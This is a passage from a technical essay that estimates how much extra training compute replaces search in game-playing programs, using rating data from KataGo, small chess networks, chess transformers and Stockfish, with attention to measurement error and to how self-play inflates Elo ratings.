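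### An exchange rate from KataGo's records

For the training half of the rate, KataGo has published the Elo of successive networks from its run of 2019–20, all playing with 1,200 visits per move. The project also recorded how many GPUs it used in each phase, so the cost of each network follows in GPU-days (one GPU running for one day):

| Days of self-play | GPU-days | Network | Elo | Elo per tenfold step since the row above |
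|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 49 | 10 blocks | −280 | – |
| 7.5 | 210 | 15 blocks | 512 | 1,250 |
| 38.5 | 1,280 | 20 blocks | 1,293 | 1,000 |
| 117 | 4,890 | 40 blocks | 1,687 | 680 |

The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, so they cannot be compared with those from goratings. Training adds less and less as the program improves, which Epoch AI also found for Hex. The run continued to day 157, when its best network reached a rating of 1,919. The last jump came almost entirely from lowering the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made at each training step, so it is weak evidence about the value of more compute.

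For the search half, the KataGo project page estimates that each doubling of speed is worth around 150–250 Elo at the several hundred playouts per move that it uses for rating games. That is 500–830 Elo per tenfold step. Dividing the last training slope by this range gives

680 / 830 ≈ 0.8 to 680 / 500 ≈ 1.4

as the exchange rate in nodes, which is in line with Jones's 1.2 for Hex. Over the same stretch of training, the network went from 20 blocks to 40 and so doubled its arithmetic per evaluation. Counted in FLOP per move, the rate drops by about 0.5, to between 0.3 and 0.9.

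These rates apply to a small change in a search of several hundred visits, whereas the following comparison removes search entirely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports 3,200 games between the 2022 network without search and an older 15-block network with 1,600 visits, played to place the 2022 network on the human scale. The 2022 network won 27 games, which puts it 823 Elo behind. The paper used a slope of about 490 Elo per tenfold increase in visits for the older network, and at that rate the two should be level when the older network has about 34 visits. If the older network's curve is as steep as the 2022 network's was between 8 and 512 visits, they would be level at about 150 visits.

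The newer network thus did with one evaluation what the older one needed 34 to 150 visits to do. The older one dates from about day 32 of the 2019–20 run and had cost about 1,050 GPU-days by then. The newer one cost at least 15,900, or 15 times as much. That gives a rate of

log₁₀(34) / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.3 to log₁₀(150) / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.8

in nodes. These are upper limits for the two visit counts, because the newer network's cost is a minimum. It also needs 4.7 times as much arithmetic per evaluation, so in FLOP the rate is only about 0.7 to 1.3.

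Training therefore replaced search at a useful rate in Go, even when the player made only a single evaluation. But 15 times as much training replaced only the first 34 to 150 visits of the older network's search. The other 823 Elo of the gap remained, and the amount of training needed to close it can only be estimated by extrapolation.

Giving a small network more search is a poor alternative to training a large one. At 1,200 visits, the final 40-block network of the 2019–20 run was 3,100 Elo stronger than the 6-block network from the run's first day, but it used 48 times the arithmetic per evaluation. With equal arithmetic, the small network could search 48 times as many positions. At 150–250 Elo per doubling, that would add 840–1,400 Elo and leave the small network at least 1,700 behind. KataGo's developers tell users with weak hardware that the later networks are probably stronger than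 the small ones despite being slower.

### Training methods and newer networks

All these rates describe one program with a fairly stable training method. Across programs, the method can matter more than the amount of compute. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years and ELF OpenGo's used 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the compute.

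Some of this saving came from dividing the search differently during training. Each self-play game produces only one result, so many quick games are best for training a network to predict results. Training it to choose moves works best with long searches, because a short search rarely changes the network's initial choice. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move were a compromise between these two needs. KataGo ran a full search of 600 playouts on a random quarter of the moves and a quick one of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. It later raised both numbers. Other savings came from extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point of the board at the end. These give the network feedback on where its predictions were wrong, which the result alone doesn't provide.

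The 2022 measurements predate KataGo's transformer networks, which the project adopted for self-play at the end of August 2026. By mid-November, its highest-rated network was a transformer. KataGo's developers describe transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and suspect that a training problem is still holding them back. The strongest transformer has learned from about 6.5 billion positions, compared with 2.9 billion for the 2022 network. The project rates its networks only in games with hundreds of playouts per move, so it does not publish how strong the transformers are at one visit. They may have narrowed the gap between raw and searching play, or raised the strength of both by the same amount, as earlier KataGo networks did.

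### How self-play stretches the scale

Nearly all of these ratings come from games between related programs, and Tian and colleagues give two reasons this inflates them. When each version is rated only against the one before it, its rating rises whenever it wins, even if it has become worse against older opponents. The final rating also depends on how many versions are in the chain. Suppose version C beats B in 75% of games and B beats A in 75%. Adding the two steps puts C 382 points above A, which predicts that C would score 90% against A. If C scored only 85% against A, the direct gap would be 301 points. When Tian and colleagues rated every 25,000th version of their network instead of every 50,000th, the same final network got a higher rating.

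KataGo's developers reduce this problem by pairing each network with a wide variety of others. They say their current ratings may still be "mildly inflated", and warn that a network rated 400 points above another may not win exactly ten games for each one it loses.

Tests of search often pit a network against itself, while tests of training compare different networks. If the search tests exaggerate Elo differences more, the calculated exchange rate between training and search will be too low. If both exaggerate them by the same factor, the rate will be unaffected.

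A recent match against a human suggests that the upper part of the Elo scale may considerably overstate differences in strength. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Even the 2022 network with 512 visits has an estimated rating over 600 points above the best human's, which implies that it would win about 98% of even games. Either one extra move is worth many hundreds of Elo at this level, or those 600 points overstate KataGo's lead over people. Three games are too few to tell which. The same doubt applies to AlphaGo Zero, because about 1,450 of the 2,130 points that search added lie above AlphaGo Lee, the strongest program whose games against a human helped to fix the scale.

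## Chess: two small networks tested across search budgets in 2026

Two chess studies from 2026 measured the effects of both training and search on networks small enough to train on one or two machines. Braun's network had almost stopped improving by the end of its training run, so training it longer in the same way could replace very little search. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) found that eight times the training data was worth about three times the search, an exchange rate of roughly 0.5. Both results are uncertain, mainly because measuring small differences in strength takes a very large number of games.

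### What each tenfold step of search added

Braun's network has 6.32 million parameters and learned entirely from self-play. Training took 2.5 days on a machine with eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent, and in that time the program played 3.25 million games. Braun then tested the finished network against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, and converted the scores to Elo with a published calibration of Stockfish's strength at fixed numbers of nodes. At each search budget the network played 100 games against each of two Stockfish settings. The main rating comes from the more evenly matched opponent:

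| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per tenfold step since the row above | Elo from the other opponent | Gain per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 1,717 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 399 | 2,328 | 306 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 2,823 | 495 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 3,068 | 245 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 3,247 | 179 |

(Playing without search takes one evaluation, so the step from none to 100 counts as two tenfold steps.)

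Each tenfold increase in searches adds roughly 400 Elo or more up to about 1,000 searches, and less than 200 beyond that. Against the other opponent, the gains fall at the same point, but by less. Draws may explain part of the drop, since 56 of the 100 games used to calculate the top rating were drawn, compared with 18 at 100 searches.

Another possible cause, evaluating several positions at once, has only a small effect. To save time, Braun evaluated four positions at once in the 10,000-search games and sixteen in the 100,000-search games. The program then has to choose some positions before it knows the values of others, which makes the search slightly worse. Braun estimates that each doubling of the number evaluated together loses about 6 Elo. Searching one position at a time would therefore add only about 13 Elo to each of the last two steps.

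Long searches still change many moves. In a separate test, Braun compared one network's moves after 600 searches with its moves after 10,000, and they agreed in 72% of positions.

### When a training run levels off

The machine's rent and workload change little from hour to hour, so training time can be used to measure training compute. Late in training, Braun rated the player 28 times over 9.2 hours, always with 64 searches per move. The last 14 ratings averaged 3 Elo higher than the first 14.

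An exchange rate needs this gain as a slope per tenfold step. The midpoints of the two sets of ratings are about 4.6 hours apart. If the run had already lasted about 60 hours, another 4.6 hours adds 8% to the total, or 0.032 of a tenfold step. The slope is then

a ≈ 3 / 0.032 ≈ 90 Elo per tenfold step of training

Near 64 searches, ten times the search adds about 400 Elo. Dividing the 90 Elo from ten times the training by 400 gives an exchange rate of about 0.2, so ten times the training would replace less than half of the search.

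The inverse of this ratio gives the training needed to make up for a tenfold cut in search. It is 400 / 90, or 4.4 tenfold increases in training compute, which is about 28,000 times as much. This figure grows without limit as the gain from training approaches zero. If the late gain had been 1 Elo instead of 3, making up for the same cut would have taken 13 tenfold increases.

The extra training needed to offset a cut in search also depends on the search budgets before and after the cut. If training helps a player with a long search as much as one with 64 searches, about 30 times the training would make up for the 137 Elo lost by going from 100,000 searches to 10,000. Replacing the whole search would take nearly 18 tenfold increases in training.

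But a difference of 3 Elo is too small to support a precise rate. A 100-game match has a standard error of about 25 Elo. If each of the 28 ratings had a similar error, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 20 Elo. A gain of 20 Elo would correspond to 650 Elo per tenfold step, close to KataGo's rate near the end of its 2019–20 run. The ratings are therefore compatible both with no gain and with a substantial exchange rate of about 1.6.

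Hourly gains can make a training run look flatter than it is. Braun's system started preparing a larger network when the current one gained less than 4 Elo per hour. At 60 hours, 4 Elo per hour is equivalent to about 550 Elo per tenfold increase in training time, because the next tenfold increase would take another 540 hours.

Braun had other reasons to think the run had levelled off. Three versions saved late in training played further matches against Stockfish. Between the first and the last, the rating rose by 16 Elo with 64 searches and fell by 52 with 400. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Braun expects that continuing the run might add tens of Elo, but not hundreds.

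A larger network did not help either. Braun built one that initially made the same predictions as the old network, then trained it further. It recovered the old network's strength but did not clearly exceed it. Judging by the number and width of its layers, it needs about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per evaluation. If the two networks were equally strong at the same number of searches, the extra training would have replaced no search and increased the computation per move, so the exchange rate in FLOP would be negative.

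All these late tests used search, but Braun also tracked the raw network, which plays without search, throughout the run. Its progress matters more for a player that isn't allowed to search. The raw network and the player with 64 searches both improved over the 2.5 days. Training therefore replaced search for at least part of the run, in that the raw network reached levels that had earlier required some search. At the end, the raw network was still about 700 Elo behind the player with 64 searches.

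### Why a plateau belongs to its recipe

A flat curve means that more of the same training would add little, but a different recipe could still raise the rating. Braun's project offers several examples. The last of its five training campaigns reached a higher rating in 2.5 days than the fourth did in three.

In one of the earlier recipes, Braun saved compute by reducing the search late in very long games and leaving those positions out of training. The network then got little practice at finishing won games, so around 30% of games ran into the length limit. More than a third of new training positions came from such games and were labeled with a shallow search's estimate of the result. These poor estimates made the next network worse at finishing games, so even more went unfinished. Spending more compute on this recipe would have produced more of the same bad data. The network could finish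 its games again after Braun restored full searches in the endgame and changed several other settings.

Techniques that save compute in one game can fail in another. Braun tried KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches in chess, with 600 searches per move on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The quick searches took 43% of the search effort, but the network did not learn to choose moves from them. Chess games are shorter than Go games, and the extra finished games did not seem to make up for the lost training in move choice.

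Alsakka's raw network plateaued at about 1,950–2,030 Elo when trained by self-play on two desktop computers. The same network plateaued at about 2,150 when trained on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. It was evidently large enough to play better than self-play had taught it to, so its size did not cause the lower plateau. Alsakka blames the small number of self-play games and estimates that AlphaZero used about a thousand times as many.

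Results from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, show that training can replace more search in chess than Braun's plateau suggests. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the source of Braun's calibration, Meloni (2021) rated one of Leela's networks at over 2,200 Elo with a single node and around 3,000 with 100. By interpolation from the table above, Braun's network needs roughly 20 searches to reach 2,200 and 2,500 to reach 3,000, which is 20 to 25 times as many as Leela's. This comparison doesn't give an exchange rate between training and search, because it doesn't include the compute used to train Leela's network.

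Network design can also move the plateau. According to a 2024 forum discussion, *Lc0 Blog Post*, Leela's raw strength rose by about 270 Elo between an older network and a newer transformer. Differences in training may also have contributed to the gain.

### Equal arithmetic, unequal time

The choice of unit decides how well the small network mentioned earlier, which Braun trained to copy one 13 times its size, compares with its teacher. The small network has 474,069 parameters, and the teacher always ran 64 searches per move:

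| What the two players have equal amounts of | Searches by the small network | Elo behind the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 64 | 291 |
| Time | 186 | 166 |
| Network arithmetic | 850 | About level |

Making the network 13 times larger improved play about as much as searching 13 times more, which takes the same amount of arithmetic. In the terms used for Connect Four, s and b were about equal.

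With longer searches, the full-sized network also needed less arithmetic than a small one to reach the same rating. Braun trained another small network, with 470,295 parameters, and rated it at 2,697 Elo with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. By interpolation, the full-sized network reaches those ratings with about 330 and 780 searches. At the higher rating, the small network needs almost 130 times as many searches, which amounts to nearly ten times as much arithmetic. Neumann and Gros found that in Connect Four, too, larger budgets favoured larger networks.

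Search did not always help weak and strong networks equally. A third small network, with 1.33 million parameters, trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when each ran 25 searches and by 258 when each ran 250. In Go, KataGo's stronger and weaker networks gained about equally from search, as Epoch AI's formula for Hex assumes. If stronger chess networks gain more, that formula underestimates the benefit of combining good training with a long search. However, the gap between Braun's full-sized network and its 470,295-parameter copy shrank slightly when the number of searches rose from 10,000 to 100,000, so the pattern may not hold for long searches.

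The amount of arithmetic a network needs poorly predicts its speed, even among networks of almost the same size. Braun compared a network with layers 128 channels wide to narrower and wider versions on one graphics card. The 112-channel version needs 23% less arithmetic than the 128-channel network but evaluated 7% fewer positions per second. The 136-channel version needs 13% more arithmetic and evaluated 42% fewer positions per second. Graphics cards handle some layer widths much more efficiently than others. Batch size also affects which network is faster. In batches of 512 positions, one deep, narrow network was 36% faster than a shallower one, but in batches of 64 it was 27% slower.

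Better software can make a chess engine stronger without more training. In *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave rewrote part of the code that runs small Leela-type networks so that it skipped multiplications by zero and moved less data through memory. The trained weights stayed the same, but the networks ran about 1.5 times faster. Given equal time, the faster versions were rated 49 to 83 Elo higher, depending on the network. The margins of error are 40 Elo or more, but the faster version scored more points in every tournament. At a fixed number of searches, the two versions would have played equally well.

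Alsakka got a bigger speed-up by evaluating positions in groups. The original program sent positions to the graphics processor one at a time and searched 633 nodes per second. With groups of 128, it searched about 7,400 per second on the same computer, nearly 12 times as many. In Braun's tests, however, evaluating sixteen positions at once lowered playing strength by around 235 Elo when the whole search had only 100 nodes.

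An exchange rate in seconds thus applies only to one combination of hardware and software, and it can change even when the network does not. A rate in FLOP is easier to apply to other machines, but it can be based on searches that a small network has no time to run.

### What more data replaced

Alsakka varied one resource at a time on a network with 3.45 million parameters, and published the results and code on a chess programming forum in July 2026. The network learned from up to 395 million positions in a public database, each with Stockfish evaluations. Training this way takes less compute than self-play because Stockfish has already done the searching. The compute Stockfish used is not counted as training compute, so the results are not directly comparable with exchange rates for self-play programs.

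These are the ratings with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,448 | – |
| 800 | 2,734 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 2,780 | 46 |
| 3,200 | 2,839 | 59 |
| 6,400 | 2,903 | 64 |
| 12,800 | 2,967 | 64 |

Alsakka summarises the later gains as about 55 Elo per doubling of the search budget, or 180 per tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. Braun's network gained a similar amount, 189 Elo, between 1,000 and 10,000 searches.

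The first 800 searches probably added well over the 286 Elo shown in the first row. That figure works out to only 30 Elo per doubling, half as much as later doublings added, whereas in Braun's tests the early searches added the most. Alsakka elsewhere rates the raw network at about 2,150 and the player with 800 searches at about 2,800, which would make the gain 650 Elo. Alsakka attributes such differences to an uncertainty of about 100 Elo in the scale, but the two ratings of the raw network are 300 apart. In an earlier series of tests, going from 100 searches to 800 added 338 Elo by itself.

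On the training side, Alsakka reports that eight times the data added about 90 Elo. At 55 Elo per doubling of search, this is worth

90 / 55 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about 3 times the search

Eight times the data is three doublings, so the exchange rate is 1.6 / 3, or a little over 0.5. It is the same in nodes and in FLOP because the network stayed the same size. (This treats training compute as proportional to data, which holds if the network sees each position equally often.)

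The difference between two of these ratings is uncertain by about 107 Elo, so the gain from the extra data could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 200 Elo. The exchange rate could then be between zero and 1.2, a range that includes Jones's figure for Hex.

The rate probably also falls as the data grows. In another experiment, Alsakka trained a simpler, fully connected network on increasing amounts of data and rated it without search. The first three doublings added 80, 93 and 82 Elo, but the last, to 375 million positions, added only 29. Changing the network type mattered more than any of these doublings. The 3.45-million-parameter convolutional network, trained on 1/22 as much data, matched a fully connected network four times its size.

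In Alsakka's ratings, extra training data closed little of the gap between raw and searching play. With about 50 million positions, the raw network was 333 Elo behind the player with 800 searches. With the full data, it was 286 behind, a change well within the error.

Doubling the network's size added 32 Elo at 800 searches, with an error of 107, which Alsakka counts as no measurable gain. That error does not rule out a gain as large as the roughly 105 Elo that came from doubling the size of a well-trained network in Connect Four. The larger chess network may also have needed more training, because it saw the data only once and, without search, played slightly worse than the small one.

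### How a coarse rating scale produced a false gain

Alsakka also tried to make each search faster. The new method split the same total of 800 simulations into up to ten stages, starting with a broad search over all moves and passing the most visited moves from each stage to a narrower, deeper search in the next. With ten stages, the program was 4.8 times faster, taking 275 milliseconds per move instead of 1,330.

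Its rating fell from 2,683 to 2,570, but each rating had a margin of ±89 Elo. The ratings showed no clear trend as the number of stages changed, so Alsakka at first treated them as equal. This made the new method appear to reach the same strength with about a fifth of the computing time.

The gain disappeared in direct matches. Alsakka played thousands of games between the staged search and the ordinary search, using the same openings for both. The staged search was about 200 Elo weaker with equal numbers of simulations and 17 Elo weaker with equal time, where the margin ran from 66 Elo weaker to 31 stronger. It saved time but lost about as much strength as an ordinary search would if it were shortened to save the same time.

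Alsakka's error formula, 800 / √games, gives a margin of ±89 Elo for 80 games. Reducing it to ±25 takes about 1,000 games. This error also affects exchange rates, because they depend on finding two players of equal strength. If each doubling of search adds 55 Elo, an error of 89 Elo changes the estimated amount of search by a factor of three, and an error of 200 Elo changes it by a factor of twelve. Estimates are least reliable where extra training or search adds little strength, because the same Elo error then produces a larger error in compute.

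Direct matches are also biased, because they tend to exaggerate differences in strength. When Alsakka played 3,200 searches against 800 with the same network, the longer search was 260 Elo stronger, compared with 105 Elo on the Stockfish ladder. Using the direct match to measure the gain from search would raise the gain per doubling from about 55 Elo to 130 and lower the exchange rate from 0.5 to 0.2. The 200-Elo deficit of the staged search may be exaggerated in the same way, but the near-tie at equal time would hardly change.

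## Chess transformers built to play without search

Braun and Alsakka worked with small networks, and both of their programs relied on search. Other researchers have tested how strong a chess program can become through training alone. They use transformers, the type of network behind language models, and train the largest on billions of examples. The best of these programs play at about master strength, but an older Leela network that searches 400 positions per move would score about 90% against them.

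### Learning from Stockfish's estimates

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish 16's estimate of a player's chance of winning after each legal move. The positions came from 10 million human games on the chess server Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion labelled moves.

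To choose a move, the program gives the network the current position with each legal move in turn, and plays the move with the best prediction. It doesn't look any further ahead, but it needs about 30 evaluations per move, compared with one for a raw network.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They also tested the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of moves:

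| Player | Evaluations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | about 30 | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | about 30 | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | about 30 | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, raw network | 1 | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, best value after one move | about 30 | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 2,470 | 95.6% |
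| Leela, raw network | 1 | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, best value after one move | about 30 | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer beat AlphaZero's network playing without search by a wide margin, but it did not beat AlphaZero when AlphaZero used search. It was also 412 Elo below its teacher, Stockfish, which was given 50 milliseconds per legal move.

The study is best known for the blitz rating of 2,895 that its largest transformer reached on Lichess over 174 games against humans. (Blitz games give each player a few minutes.) In 228 games mostly against other programs, the transformer's rating was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Humans and programs also rarely play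 each other on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and no one has tested these players at classical time controls. Outside Lichess, the only evidence from games against humans is a Leela transformer's five wins over a player rated above 2,100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The ranking of the three transformers also depends on their opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) reports ratings against Stockfish of 2,403, 2,584 and 2,505, which puts the middle transformer first.

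The Lichess player also used search in some positions. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network rated many moves as equally good and could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and to choose among them.

### Level on puzzles, behind in games

A change in the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, raised the largest transformer's puzzle score from 93.5% to 95.4%, close to the 95.6% that AlphaZero reaches with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues divide the scale of winning chances into 128 bins, and the network predicts which bin Stockfish's estimate falls into. The original loss rewarded only the probability on the correct bin, so it penalised a guess in the next bin as much as one far away. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues,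 2024) instead spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins, which adds almost no compute.

In the tournament, however, the transformer with the new loss was 171 Elo behind AlphaZero with search, which corresponds to an expected score of 27%. A puzzle lasts only a few moves and normally has one good move at each step, whereas a game requires a sound move every time, and small differences in reliability add up. A player that avoids mistakes on 99% of moves has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves without one, compared with 45% for a player that avoids them on 98% of moves.

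Puzzle scores can rank players in the wrong order. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) built a network with 6 million parameters that solved 65% of the puzzles. The smallest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues solved 86%, but was about 100 Elo weaker in games. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela transformer directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its Elo by 258. Two players with the same puzzle score therefore don't belong on the same equal-strength curve unless they also perform equally well in games.

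Puzzles show better which positions need search. Before this extra training, the same Leela transformer found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. A search can play out these forced sequences, as it can with ladders in Go. It may not need to look at many alternatives, because in 71% of the puzzle positions where the network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice.

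### How much search the larger networks replaced

None of these studies varied both training and search on one network, so none measured how much training compute replaces a given amount of search. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament allows a rough estimate, though, because it rates players with different amounts of training and search on the same scale.

The three transformers were trained on the same number of examples, so training compute grew in proportion to the arithmetic per evaluation. The 136-million-parameter network took 15 times as much compute as the smallest, and the largest took twice as much as that. The first increase added 234 Elo, or about 200 per tenfold increase in compute, and the second added 40, or about 130 per tenfold increase. The average over the whole range is 185 per tenfold increase. The figure of 130 is imprecise because each rating has a margin of about 15 Elo.

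For search, going from one evaluation to 400 simulations added 693 Elo to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. That is 266 and 218 per tenfold step. A newer and weaker player, ChessLFM, gained a similar amount from its own search. According to *CHSM8*, it gained 314 Elo for about 32 times the time per move, or 210 per tenfold step. Dividing the training slope by the two search slopes from the tournament gives

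185 / 266 ≈ 0.7 to 185 / 218 ≈ 0.85

as the exchange rate in nodes. This is below Jones's 1.2 for Hex but above the 0.5 from Alsakka's tests. It combines networks with different designs and training methods, and it leaves out the cost of the search that produced Stockfish's labels.

Arithmetic per evaluation grows as fast as training compute here, so the rate measured in FLOP per move is 1 lower than the rate measured in evaluations per move, and is negative. Enlarging the network in this way adds more arithmetic per move than it saves by replacing search.

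Monroe and Chalmers estimate that the largest transformer uses 427 billion FLOP per move, assuming 20 legal moves. With 30, it would use 640 billion. They put AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion FLOP per evaluation, so 400 simulations take about 710 billion. The two players use a similar amount of compute per move, but AlphaZero, which searches, is 171 Elo stronger.

The transformer is faster than AlphaZero, at 57 milliseconds per move against 293 on the same type of chip. But Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and was 559 Elo stronger than the transformer. If each tenfold increase in training compute added 185 Elo, closing that gap would take about 1,000 times the compute. At the slower rate of the last step, it would take about 15,000 times. Both figures extend the trend far beyond the data, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the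 gap to Stockfish.

More data also helped. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained two networks on the same million games, one with a label for each legal move and the other with a single label for each position. The first had 29 times as many labels and was 235 Elo stronger, a gain of about 160 Elo for each tenfold increase in labels. The difference disappeared when both had the same number of labels. With only 10,000 games, networks above about 7 million parameters began to memorise their training data, so a larger network helps little without enough games to train it.

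### Better architectures lower the price of a given strength

Monroe and Chalmers reached the same strength with less compute by adapting the transformer to the chessboard. Their Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input, passes information between squares in its layers, and learns how each pair of squares is related. Many transformers instead give nearby units more influence on each other, which suits text but not chess, where a bishop can attack from the opposite corner.

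Its largest version, with 240 million parameters, is rated 2,347 with one evaluation per move, 48 Elo above the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. It uses about a thirtieth as much arithmetic per move. Most of this reduction comes from evaluating the position once instead of once per legal move, since the arithmetic per evaluation falls only by a factor of 1.7.

The saving in training compute is smaller. The Chessformer trained on 15 billion examples (counting repeats) and the other network on 41 billion. Multiplying this ratio of 2.7 by the 1.7 gives about 4.5 times less training compute. The architecture may not account for all of the saving, because the Chessformer learned from games Leela had played with 600 nodes per move, not from Stockfish's labels.

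The later paper *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of architecture by training small networks on the same data for the same number of steps, but with different ways of representing the squares' positions. In its new method, the relations between squares also depend on where the pieces stand. A network using this method matched a larger one using a standard method, with 62% of the arithmetic. Another network using the new method, about the same size as the larger one, was 83 Elo stronger than it.

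An improvement of this kind has the same effect as multiplying the training compute by 1 / 0.62, or 1.6:

Elo = a × log₁₀(1.6 × training) + b × log₁₀(search) + constant

The equal-strength curve shifts by 0.2 orders of magnitude towards less training and keeps its slope, so any given strength takes 1.6 times less training, with or without search. If replacing a certain amount of search took 100 times as much training before, it still does. Over time, such improvements reduce the training needed to reach today's strength without search, but they don't help a player without search catch up with a rival that searches and uses the same architecture.

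A new architecture can improve a network's play more without search than with it. Monroe and colleagues compared a Leela transformer with an older convolutional network of almost the same size. With one evaluation per move, the transformer was rated 2,374 and the older network 2,096, a gain of 278 Elo. When both searched for the same time, the gain was only 105 to 112 Elo.

Draws could explain much of this difference, because about half of the games with search were drawn. The transformer won about four decisive games for every one it lost, which would correspond to 230–255 Elo. The new architecture may therefore have helped players with and without search about equally, as better networks did in Go.

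### Self-play without search

Leela's networks learn to imitate a search, which isn't quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz and colleagues trained the Leela transformer further on games against itself, using one evaluation per move and rewarding only the game's result. The best version gained 17 ± 8 Elo and scored 52% against the original. They picked this version after trying many settings, so its true gain is probably smaller.

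The training was short, though, at 2,000 steps and about 2 million positions, a tiny fraction of what the original network had learned from. A longer run might add more, but Miłosz and colleagues also found a limit. Training corrected many mistakes where the network already gave the right move a fair probability, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. This is probably because the network rarely plays such moves in self-play and so cannot learn that they are good. A search would eventually try them because it gives a bonus to moves it has rarely explored.

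### Positions unlike the training data

An Elo rating averages over many positions, and training replaces search much better in some of them than in others. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break down, from a losing position. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish still evaluated the position as an almost certain win. With one evaluation, the Chessformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and predicted a draw as the most likely result. No practical amount of extra search would have given Stockfish the right answer there, but this is one position that Monroe and Chalmers chose to illustrate a strength of their network.

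Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked for the opposite case. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best move, after removing positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens. They then tested it on those positions and on stranger ones, without forcing it to play legal moves:

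| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Random boards with up to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them almost anywhere, but its choice of moves suffered much more. (Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh test at the start of a game, where several moves are equally good.)

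Full games give a clearer measure. In tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network ranked third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to each of the five was 224 to 253 Elo lower in Chess960, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. AlphaZero or Leela would lose about as much from a tenfold cut in search.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last and won 107 of 500 games.

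This network is far weaker than the one that reached 2,895, so a stronger one might lose less in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues didn't test this network with search, so it is unknown how much of the lost strength search could recover. The search would also have had to rely on the network's predictions, which are worse in unfamiliar positions.

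## Conventional chess engines: what each doubling of search is worth

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, depends on search far more than the programs modelled on AlphaZero do. Its network is tiny, and it searches over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, according to its developers. Doubling the search adds about 200 Elo when such an engine examines a few thousand positions per move, but sometimes less than 20 at long thinking times. Draws hide part of the gain, so the measured gain is larger when games start from unbalanced positions.

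### Alpha-beta search and a very cheap network

A conventional engine uses a method called minimax. It looks ahead a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one player), gives a value to each position it reaches at that depth, and works backwards, keeping the highest value at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. A move's value is therefore the one that best play leads to, whereas MCTS averages the values of the positions searched after the move.

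Alpha-beta search finds the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the engine has calculated that move A leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead after the best reply. It then examines one reply to move B and finds that it would be 0.5 pawns behind. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −0.5, and the engine drops B without examining the other replies.

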